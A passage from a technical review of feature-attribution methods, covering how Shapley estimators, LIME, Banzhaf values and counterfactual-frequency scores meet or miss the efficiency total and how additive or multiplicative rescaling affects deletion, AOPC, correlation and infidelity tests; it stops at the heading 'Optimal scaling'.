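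### What newer estimators do with the total

Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 keep the constraint but build it into the regression in advance. *RelShap* (2026) describes Leverage SHAP as first giving every feature an equal share of the total and subtracting these shares from each coalition's earnings. It then fits the remainder with scores that must sum to zero. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), which uses "efficiency" in the statistical sense and not for Shapley's axiom, describes the regressions behind KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP in the same way. These regressions recover the Shapley values minus their average, and the user then adds the equal share of the total to each score. For the running example, the regression yields (−0.25, −0.25, 1.25, −0.75), and adding 0.75 to each score gives the Shapley values.

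With 100 features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50, while Leverage SHAP samples all sizes equally often. This sampling difference affects the accuracy of the differences between scores but not the sum of the scores.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits a more flexible function, with terms for groups of an odd number of features. The coefficients of these terms must sum to minus half the output difference. The method shifts the regression by a solution that meets this condition, solves for the remainder, and shifts back. The Shapley estimates then have the correct total however few coalitions the user samples.

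For all these estimators, the sampled coalitions determine only how the total is divided, so rescaling their output changes nothing beyond rounding error.

### FastSHAP: correcting during training or afterwards

FastSHAP trains a network to produce scores by minimising KernelSHAP's squared error. The network's scores do not automatically sum to the required total, so Jethani and colleagues tried two ways of imposing it. The first applies additive rescaling as the network's last step, either in both training and inference or only at inference. The second adds a penalty to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1, on the squared gap between the sum of the scores and the required total.

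They measured the average distance to Shapley values from KernelSHAP, run until it converged, on census data with 12 features and bankruptcy data with 96:

| Version | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| No rescaling, with penalty | 0.0513 | 0.0474 |
| Rescaling at inference only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Rescaling at inference only, with penalty | 0.0452 | 0.0473 |
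| Rescaling in training and at inference | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Rescaling in training and at inference, with penalty | 0.0261 | 0.0320 |

Rescaling during both training and inference reduced the distance by 54% on the census data and 28% on the bankruptcy data. The projection argument explains only the much smaller gain from rescaling at inference.

A perfect network trained without rescaling would learn the unconstrained regression scores, and additive rescaling at inference would turn these into exact Shapley values, as in the KernelSHAP calculation above. The advantage of rescaling during training must therefore come from the imperfections of a real network. One likely reason is that the network no longer has to learn the total and can use its capacity for the differences between features.

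The penalty increased the distance in all six comparisons. When distance was measured as the sum of absolute errors, the penalty reduced it slightly in one comparison, from 0.1933 to 0.1926 on census data without rescaling. In theory, the penalty becomes equivalent to the constraint as it grows, but Jethani and colleagues note that the network can't be trained effectively with very large penalties.

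The FastSHAP image experiments used neither rescaling nor the penalty. They removed image regions in order of score and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, FastSHAP scored 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.52 and KernelSHAP 0.64, although only KernelSHAP's scores were constrained to sum to a set total. Additive rescaling at inference would not change these results, because the test depends only on the order of the regions. The experiment does not show whether rescaling during training would have helped.

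### Why occlusion misses the total

In his proof, Shapley writes a game as a weighted sum of simple games, one for each set $T$ of features. The weight $m(T)$ is the joint effect of the features in $T$ beyond what smaller groups of them achieve. All the joint effects sum to the output difference.

Occlusion credits each joint effect in full to every member of its set, so the efficiency gap is

$$g = -\sum_{T}(|T|-1)\,m(T).$$

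Single-feature effects don't contribute to the gap. The product in the running example is a joint effect of 1 between two features, which gives the gap of −1. Redundant features have negative joint effects, so their occlusion scores sum to too little. For 0/1 inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and the joint effect of −1 gives a gap of +1.

Grouping features changes the gap. In the running example, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together as a single feature lowers the output by 1, and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 2, so the scores sum to 3 with no correction. On images, the size of the occluded patch also affects the gap, so occlusion maps with different patch sizes can need different rescaling factors. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game.

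The Owen value also uses groups but still scores individual features. It divides the total among the groups as the Shapley value would, then divides each group's share among its members. This preserves efficiency but not symmetry, because two features with identical effects can get different scores if they belong to different groups.

### LIME's fitted coefficients

LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one input. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. The user switches features on and off at random, records the output, and gives more weight to samples close to the original input.

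This resembles KernelSHAP without the constraint. The coefficients sum to the difference between the linear model's predictions with all features on and with all features off. But the linear model may not match the original model at either point, so this sum may not equal the difference between the original model's outputs.

The weighting determines what the coefficients measure. If it favours nearby samples so strongly that only those with at most one missing feature matter, the fit reproduces the occlusion scores, which are (1, 1, 2, 0) in the running example and sum to 4. If all samples count equally, the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0) and sum to 3. More samples would not change this part of LIME's gap.

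LIME also usually fits its linear model by ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients and so shrinks them towards zero. If the 16 on/off combinations of the running example each appear once with equal weight, and the penalty's strength is 1, each coefficient is 4/5 of its unpenalised value. The scores become (0.4, 0.4, 1.6, 0), which sum to 2.4.

Multiplicative rescaling undoes this shrinkage exactly, since multiplying by 3/2.4 gives (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0). Additive rescaling gives (0.55, 0.55, 1.75, 0.15), which makes the null feature look relevant. The opposite held for the unconstrained KernelSHAP regression, so the right formula depends on what causes the gap.

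In practice, the shrinkage is rarely this even, because features that tend to appear together in the weighted sample shrink by different amounts. Shrinkage also depends on the sample size and the weights. With 1,000 equally weighted samples, a penalty of 1 lowers each coefficient by only 0.4%, but if distance weights reduce the samples' total weight to 10, it lowers them by about 29%. LIME can also drop all but a limited number of features, and no scaling factor can restore a dropped feature's score.

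### Banzhaf values and their normalized form

In symbols, the equally weighted average that defines the Banzhaf value is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value of a feature is the expected effect of adding it when each other feature is independently present with probability $1/2$. If an effect occurs only when $k$ features are all present, adding one of them produces the effect only if the other $k-1$ are already there, which has probability $1/2^{k-1}$. Each of the $k$ features therefore receives $1/2^{k-1}$ of the effect, compared with $1/k$ under the Shapley value.

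| Features in the joint effect | Occlusion, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Sum of Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical if no joint effect involves more than two features, as in the running example. With larger joint effects, the Banzhaf values generally have the wrong sum. The normalized Banzhaf value applies multiplicative rescaling to correct it:

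$$\beta_i\,\frac{v(N)}{\sum_j \beta_j}.$$

Rescaling Banzhaf values does not turn them into Shapley values. In the game $v = x_1x_2x_3 + 0.3x_4$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the total is 1.3 and the Banzhaf values sum to 1.05.

| Scores | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ (each) | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.333 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 0.310 | 0.371 | 1.3 |
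| Banzhaf after additive rescaling | 0.3125 | 0.3625 | 1.3 |

The Shapley value ranks each of the first three features above $x_4$, while the Banzhaf value ranks them below it. Making the totals equal does not reconcile the two orders, because multiplying all the scores by a positive factor or adding a constant to them cannot change their order. The orders differ because the Banzhaf value discounts the three-way product more heavily. This discount affects only the scores of the first three features, but both corrections also raise the score of $x_4$, which was already right.

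Normalized Banzhaf values also violate 2-efficiency, the property that merging two players into one gives the merged player the sum of their scores. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, note that 2-efficiency replaces efficiency among the Banzhaf value's axioms. In the game above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have Banzhaf values of 0.25 each, and merging them gives 0.5. Their normalized values sum to 0.619, but the merged player's normalized value is still 0.5.

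Normalization also breaks linearity, as multiplicative rescaling generally does. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a tree's Shapley values could move if a few more training examples reached its leaves. Their method also works for raw Banzhaf values, because both are linear in the leaf values. It would not apply directly to normalized Banzhaf values, which are divided by a sum that itself depends on the leaf values.

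Estimating the Banzhaf value by regression needs no constraint. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) code each feature as +1/2 when present and −1/2 when absent, weight all coalitions equally, and prove that the least-squares coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. On census data with 14 features and 280 model evaluations, their sampled version had a median relative squared error of 0.0006, compared with 0.0116 for estimating each value separately by random sampling.

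An older regression recovers Banzhaf values only up to an unknown constant added to every score. Liu and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback, because they know of no efficient way to estimate the constant. The constant doesn't affect additively rescaled scores, since additive rescaling removes any constant shared by all the scores, but it would make multiplicatively normalized scores wrong.

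### How often the two orders agree

Karczmarz and colleagues tested whether Shapley and Banzhaf values rank features alike in tree models. They trained a boosted ensemble of shallow trees and a single deep tree on each of four datasets, which covered house prices, health (NHANES), health insurance and flight delays. They calculated the average number of swaps needed to turn one method's list of top features into the other's.

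| Model | Maximum depth | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Health insurance, boosted | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
| Flight delays, boosted | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| House prices, single tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, single tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Health insurance, single tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
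| Flight delays, single tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

In the boosted models, the top three features almost always agreed, and the top-ten lists differed by about one swap or less on three of the four datasets. The lists diverged in the deep single trees. The results for the two deepest trees were close to the average difference between two random orders of ten features, which is about seven swaps. The measure is harsh, though, because moving one feature from first to tenth place takes nine swaps even if the other nine keep their order.

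Karczmarz and colleagues link the larger differences to models that use many features, each with a small score. Another possible explanation is the number of features involved in each joint effect. A path through a tree of depth 4 tests at most four features, so no joint effect can involve more. A tree of depth 60 allows joint effects among many more features, and the two methods divide these effects very differently.

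Numerical error may also account for some of the divergence. On an artificial tree with known scores, errors in the Shapley software overwhelmed the results at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Even for the boosted NHANES model, different Shapley programs ranked the top ten features in different orders. The results for the deepest trees therefore reflect a difference between the methods and possibly software errors too.

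Agreement was closer for importance averaged over a whole dataset. Ranking features by their mean absolute score gave the same top 20 for three of the boosted models. Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that these averages are exactly equal if all features are 0 or 1, every combination is equally common in the data, the data also serve as the baseline distribution, and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. The result holds for any method that averages a feature's contributions with fixed weights summing to 1, including occlusion. Rescaling each prediction's scores before averaging would generally break the equality.

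In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) found similar agreement with a different game. They score features by how well fixing their values rules out adversarial examples, meaning small changes to the input that alter the prediction. Each minimal set of features that can alter the prediction has a weight. In a set of $k$ features, each member receives that weight divided by $k$ in the Shapley version and by $2^{k-1}$ in the Banzhaf version. On data about repeat offending, the two versions often had the same top features.

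### Norm-CF-Freq: a total for counterfactual frequencies

Normalization can also impose a total on scores that weren't designed to have one. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the model assigns to the other class. For a rejected loan application, it could be the same application with a higher income, which the model would accept. Some researchers generate many counterfactuals for one input and score each feature by the fraction of them in which its value differs from the original. These scores sum to the average number of changed features, not to the model's output.

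In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call this score CF-Freq and add a normalization term. In a counterfactual with $c$ changed features, each changed feature gets $1/c$ instead of 1. The final score, Norm-CF-Freq, averages these amounts over all counterfactuals. The scores always sum to 1, which equals the output difference if the output is the classifier's yes-or-no decision, coded as 1 for the input and 0 for every counterfactual.

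Norm-CF-Freq divides before averaging, so it can rank features differently from CF-Freq. Suppose one counterfactual changes only income, and another changes age, debt and job. CF-Freq gives all four features 0.5. Norm-CF-Freq gives income 0.5 and the others 1/6 each. Dividing the final CF-Freq scores by their sum would leave all four equal.

Scores that sum to the correct total may still be divided unreasonably among the features. In an example by Albini and colleagues, the decision is positive if $x_1$ holds together with either $x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$. A counterfactual switches off all four and also changes $x_5$, which the model ignores. Norm-CF-Freq gives each of the five features 1/5. For the same decision and baseline, the Shapley values for $x_1$ to $x_5$ are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

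Albini and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide if undoing any of the changes in a counterfactual restores the original decision. The changed features then have a single joint effect of size 1, which the Shapley value also divides equally among them. They extend the theorem to the Banzhaf value, arguing that it too gives each of the $c$ changed features $1/c$. With three or more changed features, only the normalized Banzhaf value does so. For example, the raw value gives each of three features 1/4.

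They then compared the scores on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two about credit and one about income. Normalization hardly affected the order of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 between CF-Freq and Norm-CF-Freq. Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals had a much larger effect. The correlation between frequency scores before and after this step ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley-based scores, which already give zero to changes that make no difference.

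## Comparisons by feature order or correlation: what rescaling leaves unchanged

Many tests of attributions, including the image test in which FastSHAP beat KernelSHAP, use the scores only to rank the features.

### Tests based on feature order

A deletion curve tracks the model's output while the tester replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring one. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. *RISE* (2018) summarises each curve by the area under it. A good order makes the output fall quickly during deletion, which gives a small area, and rise quickly during insertion, which gives a large one.

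The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in output along a deletion curve. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr],$$

where $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring features and $x_{\setminus S_k}$ is the input with those features at their baseline values.

In the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$, the occlusion scores (1, 1, 2, 0) put $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_4$. Deleting the features in this order takes the output from 3 to 1 and then to 0, where it stays. The drops from the original output are 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the AOPC, their average, is 2.75. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0) give the same order and therefore the same AOPC.

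Two related tests are common for text models. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The two tests can rank attributions differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a four-feature model whose output is 20, comparing an attribution that ranks features 2 and 3 highest with one that ranks features 3 and 4 highest.

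| Top two features | Drop when only they remain (sufficiency) | Drop after removing them (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution scores better on sufficiency, and the second scores better on comprehensiveness. Multiplying either attribution by a positive number would not change this, because its top two features would stay the same.

Other comparisons use only the two attributions and do not run the model. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that both attributions share. Spearman correlation is the correlation between the two lists of ranks, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that combines the two ideas. It gives all features outside the top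 $k$ the same average rank, adds up the differences in rank, and converts the sum to a similarity between 0 and 1. For $k = 2$, two rankings of four features that agree on first place but not on second have an overlap of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.625.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues used this measure on models that make predictions from relational databases. Removing one column at a time, a form of occlusion, often ranked the columns much like two Shapley estimators did, especially in regression tasks. It was also faster than KernelSHAP, by a median factor of 9.3. The researchers could compare these rankings without first rescaling each method's scores to a common total.

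Some practical uses of attributions also depend only on their order. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that names the factors with the largest Shapley contributions to the rejection. The procedure would name the same factors if every contribution were doubled.

### Why rescaling doesn't change the results

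Let $c$ be any positive number and $a$ any number at all. Then

$$\phi_i > \phi_j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c\,\phi_i + a > c\,\phi_j + a.$$

Multiplying one prediction's scores by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, keeps every pair of features in the same order. Each set $S_k$ therefore stays the same, as long as the software breaks ties by the same rule. Deletion curves, insertion curves, AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the attribution only through these sets. Top-$k$ overlap and Spearman correlation depend only on the sets or the ranks, so none of these results can change.

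Rescaling can change which scores count as near-ties, depending on how the threshold is set. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues group scores that lie within 1% of the range between the highest and lowest score. Multiplying all scores by $c$ also multiplies this range by $c$, and adding a constant doesn't change it, so the groups stay the same. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would treat 0.300 and 0.295 as tied, but not 3.00 and 2.95, which are the same scores multiplied by 10.

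For the same reason, order-based tests cannot detect scores with the wrong proportions. Wang and colleagues give the example $2x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs at 1. The correct scores are (2, 1), but (100, 1) has the same order and does equally well on every deletion test. A study therefore can't use such a test to show that multiplicative rescaling improved an attribution. If rescaling does change the result, the cause is a mistake or one of the following exceptions.

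### When rescaling changes the order

The most common exception is ranking by absolute value, which additive rescaling can change even though it keeps the signed order. For example, if scores of (2, −1.5) must sum to −0.5, they become (1.5, −2), and the second feature now ranks first.

Multiplicative rescaling has the opposite effect on these scores. The raw sum is 0.5, so the factor is −1 and the rescaled scores are (−2, 1.5). The order by absolute value stays the same, but the signed order reverses, so a deletion test removes the least important features first. Reversing the order in the running example would lower the AOPC from 2.75 to 1.25.

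Signs can reverse a ranking even without rescaling. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues define the value of a set of columns as the average absolute change in the prediction when all other columns are missing. Adding an important column usually lowers this value, so its Shapley value is negative under the definition as written. Software has to flip the sign or use absolute values before ranking the columns from highest to lowest.

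Some tests, including the ordering tests by Wang and colleagues, use only features with positive scores. Adding a constant to every score can change which features these tests include. For example, if scores of (2, 1, −0.5) must sum to 5.5, additive rescaling adds 1 to each, giving (3, 2, 0.5), and the third feature is now included. Multiplying the scores by a positive factor doesn't change which features are included, because every score keeps its sign.

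An added constant can also change the order of groups of different sizes. Language models often split a word into several tokens, and users add up the token scores to get a score for the word. Suppose a two-token word has a total of 3 and a four-token word has a total of 2. Adding 1 to every token score changes the totals to 5 and 6, so the four-token word now ranks higher. To avoid this, the user can add up each word's token scores first and then divide the gap equally among the words.

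### Averaging over predictions

Users often calculate a feature's global importance, or how much it matters across a whole dataset, by averaging its scores over many predictions. Rescaling gives each prediction its own factor or constant, so it can change the order of these averages even if it doesn't change the order of features within any prediction.

The next table shows two predictions from a model with two features. The required totals are 1 and 6.

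| Scores | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Average | Average of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Multiplicative | (0.8, 0.2) | (2, 4) | (1.4, 2.1) | (1.4, 2.1) |
| Additive | (2, −1) | (2.5, 3.5) | (2.25, 1.25) | (2.25, 2.25) |

The first feature is more important on average in the raw scores, but the second is more important after multiplicative rescaling. This rescaling multiplies the first prediction's scores by 0.2 and the second's by 2, so the second prediction's weight relative to the first increases tenfold. Additive rescaling lowers both signed averages by 0.25, so it keeps their order, but the first feature no longer has the higher average absolute score.

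The right average depends on the question. The average of raw occlusion scores is the average effect of removing one feature alone, but this is no longer true after rescaling. If users want each prediction to count in proportion to its output difference, they need scores whose total reflects that difference.

If a study calculates an AOPC for each prediction and then averages the AOPCs, multiplying each prediction's scores by a different positive number does not change the average. If the study instead averages the scores and then ranks the features, the same rescaling can change the ranking. Studies should therefore state whether they ranked the features before or after averaging.

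### Faithfulness correlation and sensitivity-n

Correlation tests do use the sizes of the scores. The tester removes many random subsets of features and compares the sum of the scores in each subset with the resulting drop in output. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as the Pearson correlation between these two quantities, with all subsets the same size. In symbols, this is

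$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

Pearson correlation doesn't change when one of its two variables is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Multiplicative rescaling with a positive factor therefore leaves it unchanged. So does additive rescaling, because adding $a$ to every score raises each subset's sum by $am$, which is the same for every subset since $m$ is fixed.

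*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used the same correlation to measure a property it calls sensitivity-$n$. An attribution has this property if, for every subset of $n$ features, the subset's scores sum to the drop in output from removing it. When $n$ is the total number of features, sensitivity-$n$ is the same as efficiency. No attribution can generally satisfy it for every $n$. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with redundant features. If either of two features is enough for an output of 1, sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, but sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1.

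Changing the scale of the scores can break sensitivity-$n$ without changing the correlation used to measure it. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 exactly, because each score is the drop in output from removing that feature. In the running example, multiplicative rescaling multiplies the scores by 3/4, so they no longer equal those drops, but the correlation stays at 1. When $n$ is the total number of features, there is only one subset, so the correlation is undefined. The correlation therefore can't test efficiency, although sensitivity-$n$ includes efficiency as this case.

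In the running example, the correlations over all subsets of each size are:

| Features removed | Occlusion, raw or rescaled | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Occlusion does better than Shapley values when the test removes one feature at a time, but worse when it removes larger subsets. Rescaling the occlusion scores doesn't improve their results on larger subsets, where the problem is that occlusion counts the product twice.

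Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They sampled 100 subsets of features for each size and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the subsets grew. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for capturing the joint effects of many features. All the methods did equally well on a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly.

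If the test mixes subsets of different sizes, an added constant affects the correlation because it adds more to the sums of larger subsets. In the running example, pooling all subsets of one to three features gives a correlation of 0.924 for raw occlusion scores, 0.933 after additive rescaling, and 0.924 after multiplicative rescaling. With a very large constant, each sum would mainly reflect the number of features in the subset. If subsets from different predictions are pooled into a single correlation, even multiplicative rescaling can change the correlation, since each prediction has its own factor.

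A negative factor reverses the sign of the correlation. *AttributionLab* (2023), which compares attributions with known correct answers, shows why the sign is worth reporting. On one image task, the DeepSHAP method had a negative correlation because it often gave contributing pixels the wrong sign. The ranking of methods by average correlation also agreed much less with the correct answers on this task than on a simpler single-colour task.

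Wang and colleagues propose a different way to test proportions. They remove features from the top of the ranking that together hold a given share of the total positive score. They then remove the same share starting from the bottom and compare the two outputs, since equal shares should have equal effects. Multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change the shares, but adding a constant does. For example, adding 1 to scores of (2, 1) changes the first feature's share from 2/3 to 3/5.

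On 9,600 photographs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did not clearly beat gradient-times-input on this test. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because efficiency constrains only the sum of all the scores, so the scores for some of the features need not add up to the change in output those features cause.

Infidelity, by contrast, compares the predicted and actual changes directly, so multiplying the scores can change it.

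### Normalized AOPC rescales the test result

Scores with the correct total don't make AOPC comparable across models. Edin and colleagues use two linear models, with all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

The correct scores are the coefficients, which sum to the output difference of 1 in both models. Yet the AOPC is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, each the best possible for its model. The second model relies mostly on one feature, so removing that feature lowers its output faster.

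Normalized AOPC corrects for this by measuring where a result lies between the lowest and highest AOPC that any feature order could achieve for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Both linear models then get 1. In the running example, the lowest and highest AOPC values are 1.25 and 2.75. Removing $x_1$ before $x_3$ gives an AOPC of 2.5, which becomes 0.83. The paper's displayed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every result zero or negative, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest.

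This procedure changes the test result and leaves the attribution scores unchanged, whereas multiplicative and additive rescaling do the reverse. The limits can differ greatly between models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A result of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

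Edin and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings before and after normalization agreed. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
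| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. The lowest value, 0.25, means that about 37% of model pairs switched order if there were no ties. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models, and they warn that those studies' conclusions may be misleading.

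They consider normalization unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model. This holds for a single input, because all methods share the same limits and normalization keeps their order. Over several inputs, averaging can still change the order, as it does with rescaled attributions. Suppose the AOPC can range from 0 to 0.3 on one input and from 0 to 0.8 on another. Method A scores 0.25 and 0.40 on these inputs, and method B scores 0.10 and 0.60. B has the higher raw average (0.35 against 0.325), but A has the higher average after normalization (0.67 against 0.54). This may explain why the method rankings in the table also shifted slightly.

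Finding the limits takes many model runs. An exact search tries all $n!$ orders, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. With five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a high-end GPU.

### The test's baseline can decide the winner

Deletion and insertion tests replace missing features with values that can differ from the attribution method's baseline. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original deletion test replaced pixels with a constant such as black or the average colour, while the insertion test started from a blurred copy of the image.

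The choice of what replaces deleted features can favour some methods over others. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 image classifier and over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on whether the replacement was, for example, a constant, noise or a local average.

The effect occurs even in linear models. Take $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (4, 1). Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 4, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 3. Adding noise to $x_2$ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to $x_1$. A test that replaces features with zeros therefore supports gradient-times-input, which gives (4, 3), while a test that adds noise supports the plain gradient, which gives (1, 3). Picard and colleagues likewise find that, in linear models,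 different methods are optimal for the two kinds of replacement.

Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this unfairness. The gradient-times-input scores already sum to 7, the output difference from a baseline of zeros. Multiplying the plain gradient by 7/4 gives (1.75, 5.25), which has the same total but still puts $x_2$ first, so the choice of replacement values still decides which method wins.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across baselines in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, but this doesn't make them more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network had trained on, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that methods score well on the insertion test mainly by quickly restoring a familiar-looking image.

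They propose a separate baseline image for each network, optimised so that the values entering its last layer are close to zero. This baseline removed information more effectively than standard baselines while staying closer to the training data, though the optimisation may not find the best image. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) examined how the results of several faithfulness tests varied with the baseline, and recommends running each test with more than one baseline.

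## Comparisons that test predicted output changes: where rescaling can reverse the result

Attribution scores can also be treated as numerical predictions. If a feature scores 2, removing it should lower the output by 2, and removing several features should lower the output by the sum of their scores. A test of these predictions depends on the size of the scores, so rescaling can change which method performs best.

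### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation between predicted and actual changes with their mean squared difference, which they call infidelity. The tester subtracts a random amount $I_i$ from each feature and calculates

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The product $I^{\top}\phi$ is the predicted drop in output, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

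In this formula, each score must be an effect per unit of the feature, as a gradient is. Occlusion scores and Shapley values instead describe the effect of moving a feature all the way from its baseline to its actual value. For such scores, the tester removes random sets $S$ of features and calculates

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

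The perturbations determine which attribution has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove four results of this kind:

| Perturbation | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Move all features to the baseline at once | Any efficient attribution |
| Remove one feature at a time | Occlusion |
| Shift one feature at a time by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| Remove sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |

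The last result also needs KernelSHAP's constraint that the scores are efficient.

Infidelity has the units of the output squared, so doubling a model's outputs quadruples it. This makes comparisons between models or datasets unreliable. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 16.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean it explained the ImageNet model 67 times better. Training a digit classifier to resist adversarial examples reduced the infidelity of gradient-times-input from 2.42 to 0.36, but part of that reduction could reflect smaller output changes.

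Dividing infidelity by the average squared output change removes the units. That average is also the infidelity of an attribution that gives every feature a score of zero, so a method with a higher infidelity predicts the output changes less accurately than scores of zero would.

### Optimal scaling

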